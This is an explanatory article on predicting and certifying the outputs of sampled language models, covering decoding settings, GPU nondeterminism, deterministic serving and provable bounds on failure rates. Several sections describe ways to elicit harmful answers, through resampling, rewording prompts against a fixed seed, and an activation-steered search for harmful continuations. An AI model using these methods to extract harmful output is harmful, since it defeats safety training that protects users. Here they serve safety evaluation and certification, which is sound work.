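# Predicting the outputs of stochastic AI systems before deployment and certifying their behaviour

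## What is there to predict when an AI system samples its output?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents, produce text one small piece at a time. Their output is usually stochastic, meaning that it depends partly on chance. Two people can send the same request to the same model and receive different answers, one sound and the other wrong or even dangerous. This makes it harder for developers, auditors and regulators to predict how a product will behave once people use it. Some of them also want a certificate, which is a statement that a named system meets a stated bound under stated conditions, with the evidence for it.

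Even when a model samples its output at random, we can predict how likely each output is, just as someone who knows how a die is loaded can give the odds of each face but not the result of a single throw. A language model draws each word from a set of probabilities that changes after every word, and people who hold the model's files can compute those probabilities exactly. The difficulty is in getting from the probabilities of single words to those of whole answers, and from there to the answers that millions of users will receive.

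### One step of generation

A language model produces text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the text so far, called the context, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can be positive or negative, and a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. A program then samples a token, which means drawing it at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program draws an end-of-text marker or the text reaches a length limit.

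The softmax contains a setting, the temperature $T$. If $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, its probability is

$$P(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only three tokens existed and that, after the words "The weather today is", the model gave "sunny" a score of 2, "cloudy" 1 and "cold" 0. At temperature 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the middle column of probabilities below.

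| Token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| cloudy | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| cold | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

A low temperature sharpens the probabilities and a high one flattens them, but no temperature above zero brings any of them down to zero.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares sampling a token to throwing a dart blindly at a line of length 1, on which each token covers a stretch as long as its probability. At temperature 1, "sunny" covers the line from 0 to 0.665, "cloudy" covers the part from there to 0.910, and "cold" covers the rest, so a dart that lands at 0.80 selects "cloudy". The dart's position is a number from a pseudo-random generator, a procedure whose results look random but are determined by a single starting number, the seed. The same seed,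 probabilities and sampling program therefore produce the same text.

The sampling program matters because the dart method is not the only way to pick a token. Many implementations divide each score by the temperature, add separate random noise to each result, and take the token with the highest total. Aboulalaâ proves that, with the right noise distribution, every token keeps exactly the probability that the softmax gave it. But the same seed tends to produce different texts under the two methods, so a recorded seed is of little use for reproducing a text unless the software that used it is also recorded.

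If a model samples from its full vocabulary and implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one of them, and everything after it builds on the mistake. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that text sampled this way was incoherent, while the longer texts that models scored highest were often repetitive and awkward. Developers responded by removing the least probable tokens before sampling, which is known as truncation. Top-k truncation keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p, which the 2019 paper introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains that top-p is meant to let the set grow and shrink. After "The capital of France is", a fixed $k$ of 20 keeps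 nineteen poor candidates, and after "The story begins with" it may discard good ones.

These settings interact, so the order in which a program applies them can change the probabilities. In the weather example, suppose the temperature is 0.5 and top-p is 0.8. If the program applies the temperature first, the probability of "sunny" rises to 0.87, which passes the 0.8 threshold on its own, so "sunny" becomes certain. If the program truncates first, "sunny" and "cloudy" both remain, and the temperature then sets their probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12. Temperature usually comes first, but Aboulalaâ notes that this is only a convention. The decoding settings (temperature, truncation rules, length limit and the other choices that turn probabilities into text) are therefore part of the system under study, including when the study is a mathematical proof about a model. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents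 a program for bounding the probability that a model's output breaks a rule, treats the decoding settings as defining the distribution that its bounds describe, and requires them to stay the same throughout generation.

Greedy decoding removes the random choice by always taking the most probable token. It is also called "temperature 0" because sampling from the softmax approaches greedy decoding as $T$ shrinks towards zero, although the formula would divide by zero at $T = 0$. In theory, greedy decoding makes the output a fixed function of the prompt, but real servers can still return different text for the same prompt.

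### From one token to a whole text

The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier ones in place. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ made of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$,

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A long text can be improbable even when each of its tokens is likely, because its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps. Greedy decoding would produce the text made of those 100 tokens, but sampling would produce it with a probability of $0.9^{100}$ (about 0.0027%), or about once in 37,600 attempts.

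The greedy output is not necessarily the most probable text either. If the 10% alternative at the first step leads into a stock phrase that the model completes with near certainty, that text has a probability of almost 10%, several thousand times that of the greedy output. An evaluator who reads only the greedy output sees one possible output, and it may be an unusual one.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effective number of next tokens a model chooses among at each step. This "branching factor" is the exponential of the average entropy per token. It equals 5 if the model always gives five tokens equal probability, and 1 if the model is always certain. A step with one token at 0.9 and another at 0.1 scores about 1.4. In models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, alignment tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant,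 cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. The factor also tended to drop as an answer went on. Assistants are therefore much more predictable than models without alignment tuning, at least in these two families, which are no longer recent. But even a factor of 1.2, if it held for 100 tokens, would be equivalent to about 80 million equally likely texts.

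### Three targets of prediction

An evaluator can try to predict the exact output, the probability that the output to a given prompt has some property, or the rate of that property over a population of prompts. People easily confuse these targets, and predicting one well can be of little help in predicting another.

Predicting the exact output requires knowing the prompt, the decoding settings, the seed and the software. Engineers want this kind of prediction when they replay an incident or check that an update changed nothing. It provides almost no evidence about safety, because a different seed can produce a different output.

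For the probability of a property, somebody first has to say which outputs have it. That is the work of the judge: the rule, classifier or person that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, allow for a list of forbidden words, a trained neural network or a human moderator. Write $J(y)=1$ if the judge calls output $y$ a failure and $J(y)=0$ if not. The per-prompt failure probability is then

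$$p(x)=\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\,J(y)$$

that is, the chance that one sampled output to the prompt $x$ is a failure. Other papers call it the elicitation probability or the query risk. The sum runs over every possible output, far too many to list. The value also belongs to particular decoding settings. With one prompt and one model, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful output in their samples at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

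*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how far $p(x)$ can be from the result of a single test. The researchers put 313 harmful requests from a public test set, StrongREJECT, to five openly available models, without any tricks to get round the safety training. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, Llama produced at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Phi-4 went from 1.0% to 27.1%. Llama and Qwen had the same greedy score but were about ten percentage points apart under repeated sampling, and none of the five models was as safe as its greedy score suggested.

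Some of that rise may come from the judge, a language model that scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Angell and colleagues counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then sampling 10,000 answers per request would produce at least one false alarm on about 63% of requests, even with a model that never fails. The statistic "at least one failure in 10,000" is therefore very sensitive to the judge's errors. The failure probability is less sensitive, since such a judge would inflate it by no more than 0.0001, but if the true probability were lower than that, false alarms would outnumber real failures.

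The last target brings in the users. A prompt distribution is the population of prompts, with their frequencies, to which a claim about behaviour applies. If $D$ is that distribution, the failure rate is the average of the per-prompt probabilities over it:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,]$$

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* studies the special case of greedy decoding, where each prompt either always fails or never does, and the only chance is in which prompt arrives. Sampling adds a second source of chance, the output drawn for each prompt, so systems with the same average failure rate can behave very differently. One system might fail once in 10,000 tries on every prompt, while another might fail every time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. A million requests drawn from $D$ would produce about 100 failures in either system.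 In the first system, anyone who keeps resending a request will eventually get a failure, and there is no particular prompt to block. In the second, resending a request doesn't change whether it fails, and a developer who finds the bad prompts can deal with them.

For this reason, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports more than an average. Its measures include the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold and the chance of at least one failure over $n$ prompts with one answer each, $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p(x_i))$. The second measure depends heavily on the number of prompts. With a failure rate of one in a million and a million requests a day, a developer should expect one failure a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

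A certificate of behaviour in public use must give the rate of that behaviour over a prompt distribution, or a bound on the rate, and name the distribution, the judge and the decoding settings. The per-prompt probability is enough only when the prompts are known beforehand, as in an automated process that always sends the model the same few instructions. No safety certificate requires predicting the exact output.

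### What holding the weights gives, and what it leaves open

White-box access means access to a model's weights (the numbers set by training), its internal activations and its decoding settings. Evaluators with this access can compute the probability of every possible next token after any context, exact up to the rounding of the computer's arithmetic. They can also run the model once over a finished text to get the probability of each token in it, and so of the whole text. Jones and colleagues used this method to measure how likely a model was to produce a specific sentence of dangerous chemical information. The method takes little compute, but they acknowledge that the probability of one sentence may not reflect the probability of useful instructions in any wording.

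Customers who reach a model only through a company's servers have much less information to work with. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells customers to leave temperature, top-p and token log-probabilities out of their requests unless they switch the model's reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, does not allow. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k setting in a request. An outside tester of these models can send prompts, collect answers and count the failures, but needs the developer's cooperation to use nearly any method that starts from token probabilities.

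Reasoning makes the calculation harder, even for someone with access to the model's weights. Many current models write long reasoning before the answer that the user sees, and the product formula gives the joint probability of the reasoning and the answer. The probability of the answer alone is the sum of these joint probabilities over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it.

A model's outputs depend partly on things that are not in its weights. The seeds of future conversations do not exist yet, and server conditions, such as which other requests the hardware is processing at the same moment, can change the arithmetic. Evaluators can average over the seeds, since the model's probabilities already describe what happens across all of them. Future prompts are a harder problem. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the study by Jones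 and colleagues, compares the thousands of examples in a typical evaluation with the billions of queries that a model may process in a day. Users write those queries after the evaluation, and some will be trying to make the model fail.

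## Can the exact output be known in advance?

In principle, an evaluator who has the weights, decoding settings, prompt, seed and sampling software can learn the exact output in advance by running the model. This takes as much computation as the later run, because the evaluator has to compute every token in order. A company that plans to send a model the same 200 instructions every night could learn all 200 outputs this way before deployment. However, the calculations in the trial run have to match those in the later run to the last digit, and the servers that run large models don't normally produce such a match even for two copies of the same request.

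### Why the same request can get different answers

Computers keep a limited number of digits for each number and round after every operation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) illustrates this with a format that keeps three digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which the format stores as 1250.

Rounding makes the order of addition matter. If we keep only three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If we add the two 4s first, we get 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to the true total of zero.

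A language model computes each token's score by adding up many products, and because of rounding, adding them in a different order can give slightly different scores. This usually doesn't change the output, because the top token scores well above the rest. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can swap their ranking, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token.

When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models, the results were identical to the last bit. The lab disputes a common explanation for why the order of additions would change between two runs of the same program, which is that GPUs do many additions at once and combine the results in whatever order they finish. Kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's operations on the chip, can combine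 results this way, but the ones that generate text don't need to. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return exactly the same outputs.

A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, so no single user controls which requests are processed together. The size of the batch affects how the kernels divide the work. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can compute a whole sum. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum into parts, assigns them to different cores and adds the partial results at the end. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the text one person receives can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

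A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives each request the same result regardless of batch size. Most standard kernels lack this property. Recording the seed doesn't solve this problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the random draws but leaves the numerical differences in place.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including Feynman's date of birth, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical throughout. One prompt isn't enough to estimate how often outputs differ in general, but the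 comparison is good evidence that the original kernels' sensitivity to batch size caused the differences, because only the kernels had changed.

### How large the differences are

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16, a widely used number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, the results of greedy decoding varied greatly across configurations for models that write out long reasoning. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, averaged over the problems.

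The small test set accounts for part of the swing in accuracy, since each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was only 1 point, although over 90% of its responses differed somewhere between configurations. Many of the differing responses must still have reached the same final answer.

Yuan and colleagues repeated the test with FP32, a format that keeps about seven digits, and with random sampling at temperature 0.7. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME'24 in percentage points. The greedy columns cover all 12 configurations and the sampling column covers six.

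| Model | Greedy, BF16 | Greedy, FP32 | Average of 64 samples, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.42 |

The last column matters most for certification. An average over many random samples varied much less between machines than the score from a single greedy run, even in the coarse format. An evaluator estimating a rate can therefore tolerate rounding differences that would make a prediction of the exact text wrong.

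The remaining question is why such small errors change so many texts. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, answered it by measuring how often the two leading tokens are nearly tied. At about 1% of 2.6 million positions, the gap between their scores was below 0.1. If no other token has much probability, that is a split of 52.5% to 47.5% or closer. Let $g$ be the gap at a position and $\Delta$ the amount by which it changes when the model moves to another type of GPU. The chance $f$ that the leading token flips, and the chance that two texts of $L$ tokens differ, are then

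$$f=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\big[P(g<|\Delta|)\big],\qquad P(\text{texts differ})=1-(1-f)^L$$

In BF16 the median shift was 0.063. For small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below $x$ was roughly $0.1x$, so a shift of 0.063 puts about 0.63% of positions at risk. It flips half of those, because only a shift in one direction closes the gap. Over 1,000 tokens, that gives a 96% chance of at least one flip. With FP32 arithmetic, the median shift between two of the GPU types was 0.000018, and the same calculation gives about 0.09%. Cooper and colleagues compared the full version of this estimate with 18 measured divergence rates, and the median ratio of predicted to measured was 1.5.

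The number of near-ties shrinks in proportion to the gap, so ten times more precision leaves a tenth as many flips. Only exact agreement removes them all.

Rounding also affects random sampling. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times in each setting, on one chip at a time, and recorded the token probabilities instead of the text. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. This happens because, with two candidate tokens, the softmax turns a change of $\delta$ in the gap between their scores into a change of about $q(1-q)\delta$ in a probability $q$. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.525, but one of 0.99 rises only to 0.991.

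The relative change in probability also matters for studying rare failures. Fu and colleagues found that the scores themselves varied by similar amounts at every level of probability. If the score of a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 rises by 0.1, its probability becomes about 1.1 in 10,000. Such 10% errors can add up over a long text, but each is far too small to turn a rare token into a common one.

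### What identical output costs

Engineers can remove these differences if they accept a slower system. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short outputs on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds, and the first deterministic version took 55. A deterministic version with a better kernel for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, took 42 seconds.

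Two widely used open programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown in SGLang at about 34%, and treats identical output as an engineering problem with no fundamental obstacle. The slowdown can also affect users who didn't ask for deterministic output. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed it forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. *LLM-42* proposes a system that generates text the fast way, checks it against a replay with a fixed order of addition, and goes back to correct any mismatch.

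Other designs keep most of the standard kernels and control the batch instead. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to standard shapes, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout for the runs that have to match. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which has the lowest overhead so far, fixes only the few batch-dependent values that the software uses to select a kernel. On two larger models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes.

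An evaluator should not assume that a mode is deterministic because it is called that. *Vosti* (2026) defines a system as deterministic if, for a fixed model, configuration, prompt and random generator state, every run gives identical scores at every position. Its tests varied the batch size, how the server split long prompts, and the reuse of stored results from earlier requests. The deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang both produced mismatched scores.

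Even with batch-invariant kernels, changing the type of GPU can change the output, because different chips use different kernels and internal arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues tested three models on four sets of problems, using three types of NVIDIA GPU. With standard BF16 software, the greedy answer differed between at least two of the GPU types on 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the test.

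One remedy, Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in FP32. It reduced the differences to about 0.5% of problems or less. Cooper and colleagues went further with ReproFuse. It fixes the order of every addition in the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, and uses only instructions that a published standard defines to the last bit. No answers differed in 11 of the 12 tests, and in the twelfth, answers differed on one problem. Cooper and colleagues traced that case to an attention kernel that ReproFuse does not cover, so the exact guarantee applies only to the linear layers. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, but it is not necessarily faster than standard software.

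Some differences in the same experiments had a cause unrelated to arithmetic. The standard prompt format of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so test runs that continued past midnight sent the model different prompts. This alone created differences on up to 37.6% of problems that otherwise had none. Replaying an output therefore requires the full text that reached the model, including any text the software added to the user's words.

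### Fixing the seed and certifying the result

If a developer does all of this and then fixes the seed permanently, each prompt has exactly one output, so testing a prompt once shows how the system will always respond to it. The system can still fail on untested prompts, but a prompt that would have failed only some of the time now fails either every time or never.

Write $y(x,s)$ for the output to prompt $x$ with seed $s$, and let $J$ and $D$ be the judge and the prompt distribution, as before. With the seed fixed at $s$, the failure rate is

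$$r_s=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[J(y(x,s))\big],\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_s[r_s]=r$$

where $r$ is the failure rate of the same system with random seeds. The second equation holds because averaging over prompts and then over seeds gives the same result as averaging in the opposite order. A developer who picks a seed blindly should therefore expect the failure rate that the system had before. If every prompt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure and users sent ten million different prompts, about 1,000 of those prompts would now fail every time and the rest never would.

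A particular seed can do better or worse than this average, because the same random numbers are reused for every prompt. In the dart comparison from the previous section, the first dart would land on the same point of the line each time, and that point might repeatedly avoid or hit a dangerous opening word. The developer could search for a seed that does better, but many seeds could pass a test by chance. A seed with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of showing no failures in a test of 10,000 prompts, so about 370 of 1,000 such seeds would pass if their results were independent.

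With a fixed seed, resending a prompt no longer gives attackers another chance of success, but rewording it slightly can. If each rewording acted as an independent draw, 10,000 rewordings would give an attacker the same chance of success as 10,000 resends without a fixed seed. Once an attacker finds a prompt that works, it works every time, for everyone who copies it. The developer can reproduce the failure just as easily and block that prompt, but this may not block similar prompts.

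The good reasons for determinism come from auditing and testing. Cooper and colleagues point to finance, healthcare and law, where a firm may have to replay a model's exact response for an auditor, and to software testing, where engineers need to know whether an answer changed because of an update or because of rounding. Exact replay would also help with certificates. An auditor who had the logged prompt and seed could rerun the request and check whether the certified weights produce the logged answer. A match would support the claim that the system in use is the one the evaluators tested, though it would not show that the system is safe.

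Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, accept determinism for debugging, regression tests and some audits, but oppose it as the normal way to run or evaluate models. On safety, they argue that testing only one greedy answer per prompt hides failures that sampling would reveal. Angell and colleagues measured this gap in real models. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues calculate that if a prompt's greedy answer is harmless but each sampled answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 15% chance that at least one of 16 samples will be harmful.

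Joshi and colleagues also compared greedy and sampled answers on reworded versions of four standard language tests. With greedy decoding, Claude's accuracy on the reworded questions was 79% to 82% of its accuracy on the originals, compared with 85% to 91% with sampling. But the sampled result was a majority vote over ten answers, and the greedy result was a single answer. The benefit may come from voting, in which case a user who receives one sampled answer would not get it.

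Their argument is strongest when developers test a model with greedy decoding and then release it with random sampling. If the released product also decodes greedily, the test measures the right system, though only on the prompts tested. Deterministic computation also doesn't require greedy decoding. *Vosti* defines the state of the random generator as one of the inputs, so an evaluator can draw 10,000 answers with 10,000 recorded seeds, estimate the failure probability from them, and replay any answer exactly. Joshi and colleagues distinguish identical output from distributional reproducibility, in which the frequencies of different outcomes stay the same across seeds, hardware and batches. A certificate that states a failure rate needs those frequencies to be stable, while identical text only makes the evidence easier to check.

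### Does it matter if the system is smarter than the evaluator?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, raises a more general objection that does not depend on rounding. He argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system that is smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, but the system is by definition smarter than any person. His practical examples are game-playing programs such as Deep Blue and AlphaZero, whose developers could predict that the program would try to win but not which moves it would make.

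Someone can predict a decision without being smart enough to make it, and this is the weak step in Yampolskiy's proof. If two computers run the same deterministic chess program from the same position, someone who watches the first can announce every move of the second without knowing how to play. An evaluator with a model's weights can likewise run a copy of the model, which takes computing power but not superior intelligence. Yampolskiy could answer that the evaluator and the copy together are as capable as the system, so the proof still holds. But the proof would then rule out only unaided human prediction, and evaluators use computers.

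Some of the results that Yampolskiy cites allow that running a program reveals what it will do. Stephen Wolfram claims that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them, and Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian make a similar remark about verifying what an algorithm will do. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behaviour. But a language model with a length limit always stops, so one run shows what it does with one prompt and one seed. The set of all possible prompts up to a fixed length is also finite, but it is too large to test in full. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ prompts of just ten tokens.

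Running a copy therefore overcomes the difference in intelligence, but it cannot predict responses to prompts that the evaluator has not seen, because the copy needs the same input as the original. Systems that browse the web or use other software also take in pages and results that do not exist at the time of evaluation. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Rahwan and Cebrian similarly argue that some behaviours of complex AI agents appear only when the agents interact with the world and with each other.

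Even if we accept the proof, it does not establish Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. People can sometimes rule out an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. For example, if a chess program's software rejects illegal moves, we know its next move will be legal without knowing which move it will be.

He also says that statistical predictions can still do better than chance, and he cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes that no shortcut can predict in full detail. They found that some of these become predictable when described more coarsely. The share of a language model's outputs that fail is a coarse description of this kind, and an evaluator may be able to estimate it without knowing any of the outputs in advance.

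## Can the odds of a bad output be calculated from the weights?

An evaluator who holds the weights can compute the probability of any single output, so they could in principle find a prompt's failure probability $p(x)$ by adding up the probabilities of all the outputs that fail. This works for systems with only a few possible outputs. Other systems have far too many, so evaluators have to either prove a bound on $p(x)$ or estimate it without proof.

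### The tree of possible outputs

The possible outputs to one prompt form a tree. It starts from the empty text and branches at each step into every token that could come next, until the end-of-text marker or the length limit. Each branch has the probability that the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the text so far. A complete output is a leaf of the tree, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path to it.

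Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. If its answers can be up to 128 tokens long, the tree of possible answers has about $128{,}256^{128}$ leaves, or roughly $10^{654}$. A computer checking a billion billion leaves every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$. A smaller model would not help, because the number of leaves depends only on the vocabulary and the length limit.

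But evaluators don't always have to visit every leaf. Suppose the judge fails any text that contains a forbidden word, and a three-token beginning already contains one. All continuations of that beginning then fail, and their probabilities add up to the probability of the beginning, since the model has to continue it in some way. If the model writes those three tokens with a probability of 0.001, the evaluator can add 0.001 to the total probability of failure and skip the more than $10^{638}$ leaves below that point.

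This shortcut works only if adding more text can never turn a failed output into a passing one. A list of forbidden words meets this condition, but many sensible judges do not. A judge checking for factual errors would fail "The Earth is flat" but should pass "The Earth is flat, according to an old myth". With such a judge, the evaluator has to follow each branch to its end.

### Proving a minimum failure rate

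Nazeri and colleagues use the shortcut to compute a sound lower bound, which is a limit proved to hold, with no statistical confidence attached. Let $F$ be the set of failing beginnings that a search has found so far, none of which is the start of another. Then

$$p(x)\;\ge\;\sum_{s\in F}P(s\mid x)$$

The full failure probability is a sum of positive terms, and the right-hand side contains some of them. The lower bound therefore holds even if the search has missed some failures, and finding more of them raises it.

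It also doesn't matter how the search found its failures, which leaves evaluators free to use methods that come with no guarantee. Nazeri and colleagues steer their search with the model's internal activations. They first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, written by a model without safety restrictions. They run these responses through the model under test, average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations that tends to go with harmful text. Each unfinished text $s$ then gets the score

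$$f(s)=\Big(\frac{b}{|s|}+\sum_{\ell}\cos\big(v_\ell,\,r_\ell(s)\big)\Big)\,P(s\mid x)$$

where $|s|$ is its length in tokens, $r_\ell(s)$ is its activation at layer $\ell$, and $v_\ell$ is the harmful direction at that layer. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they are opposed. The constant $b$ gives short texts a bonus, so that the search doesn't abandon a branch because its first few tokens look harmless.

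At each step, the program takes the text with the highest score and extends it by each of the 10 or 20 most probable next tokens. If an extension fails the judge, the program adds its probability to the bound and stops extending it. The program uses half of its computing time for this search and the other half to complete promising texts, always with the most probable token, until they fail or reach the length limit. A poor harmful direction would make the program waste time on the wrong branches, but the bound would still hold, because the probabilities in the sum come from the original model and the direction affects only which texts the program explores.

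In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B a request for dangerous information and used a list of three forbidden terms to judge the answers. The search and ordinary random sampling were each limited to about 1,000 tokens. Sampling produced no failures at any temperature, so its lower limit on the probability of failure was zero and its upper limit depended only on the number of answers. The upper limits below come from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for turning a count of failures into a range with 95% confidence. All the rows use top-k truncation with $k=10$.

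| Temperature | Upper limit from sampling | Lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8% | $3.8\times10^{-19}$ |
| 0.4 | 4.2% | $2.3\times10^{-10}$ |
| 0.6 | 4.7% | $7.8\times10^{-8}$ |
| 0.8 | 4.9% | $6.0\times10^{-7}$ |
| 1.0 | 5.2% | $4.3\times10^{-7}$ |

An upper limit of 5.2% corresponds to about 69 answers without a failure. If the true probability at temperature 1 equalled the lower bound, an evaluator would need more than two million answers on average to see one failure. The search established that lower bound with 1,000 tokens. But the two methods together still leave a range from about 1 in 2 million to 1 in 20, which is too wide for most decisions.

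The bound at temperature 0.2 is so small because lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the odds of one token against another to the fifth power. If a token that leads to a failure has odds of 1 to 99 against a refusal at temperature 1, its odds at 0.2 are about 1 to 9.5 billion. A difference between two lower bounds doesn't always reflect a difference in safety, however. The bound is higher at temperature 0.8 than at 1.0, but the search may have found a larger share of the failures at 0.8.

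The bounds can also be very loose. When Nazeri and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a different harmful request at temperature 1, 8.6% of the sampled answers failed, and the Clopper–Pearson interval gave a lower limit of 2.4%. The search proved a lower bound of only $4.2\times10^{-9}$, millions of times smaller. This is probably because the model could fail in many different wordings, each with a tiny probability, and a search of 1,000 tokens can reach only a few of them. Sampling doesn't require listing the wordings, so it works better when failures are common.

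### Which sampler the bound covers

The program reads the token probabilities after applying the temperature and the top-k truncation, so its bounds apply to a product that samples with the same settings. Whether they also apply to a product without truncation depends on whether the program rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which Nazeri and colleagues don't say.

If the calculation doesn't rescale the probabilities, each term in the sum is the product of the original probabilities, and the bound holds for both samplers because rescaling could only make the failures more likely. If it does rescale them, the bound may be too high for the full vocabulary. For example, if the ten most probable tokens hold 90% of the probability at every step, rescaling would multiply the probability of a 20-token text by $(1/0.9)^{20}$, or about 8. This factor is small compared with the range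 in the table, but an error of that size would still invalidate the bound as a proof.

In the half of the procedure that completes promising texts, the published pseudocode also never removes a finished text from the list of candidates. It could therefore count the same failure twice, and the sum could exceed the true probability. The program that produced the results may handle this correctly, but anyone who rebuilds the method has to add the removal step.

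### What a lower bound can settle

A lower bound on the failure rate can show that a model breaks a safety requirement, but it can't show that the model meets one. If a developer had promised fewer than one failure in 10 million attempts on the Llama 3.2 prompt, the bound of about 4 in 10 million at temperature 1 would prove the promise false. A promise of fewer than one in a million would be consistent with the bound, but it could still be false, because the bound doesn't rule out a true failure rate as high as 1%.

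The search can return a bound of zero either because the model hardly ever fails on a prompt or because the search looked in the wrong place. It returned exactly zero for Microsoft's Phi-4 on one prompt at temperature 0.2, and either explanation could be right.

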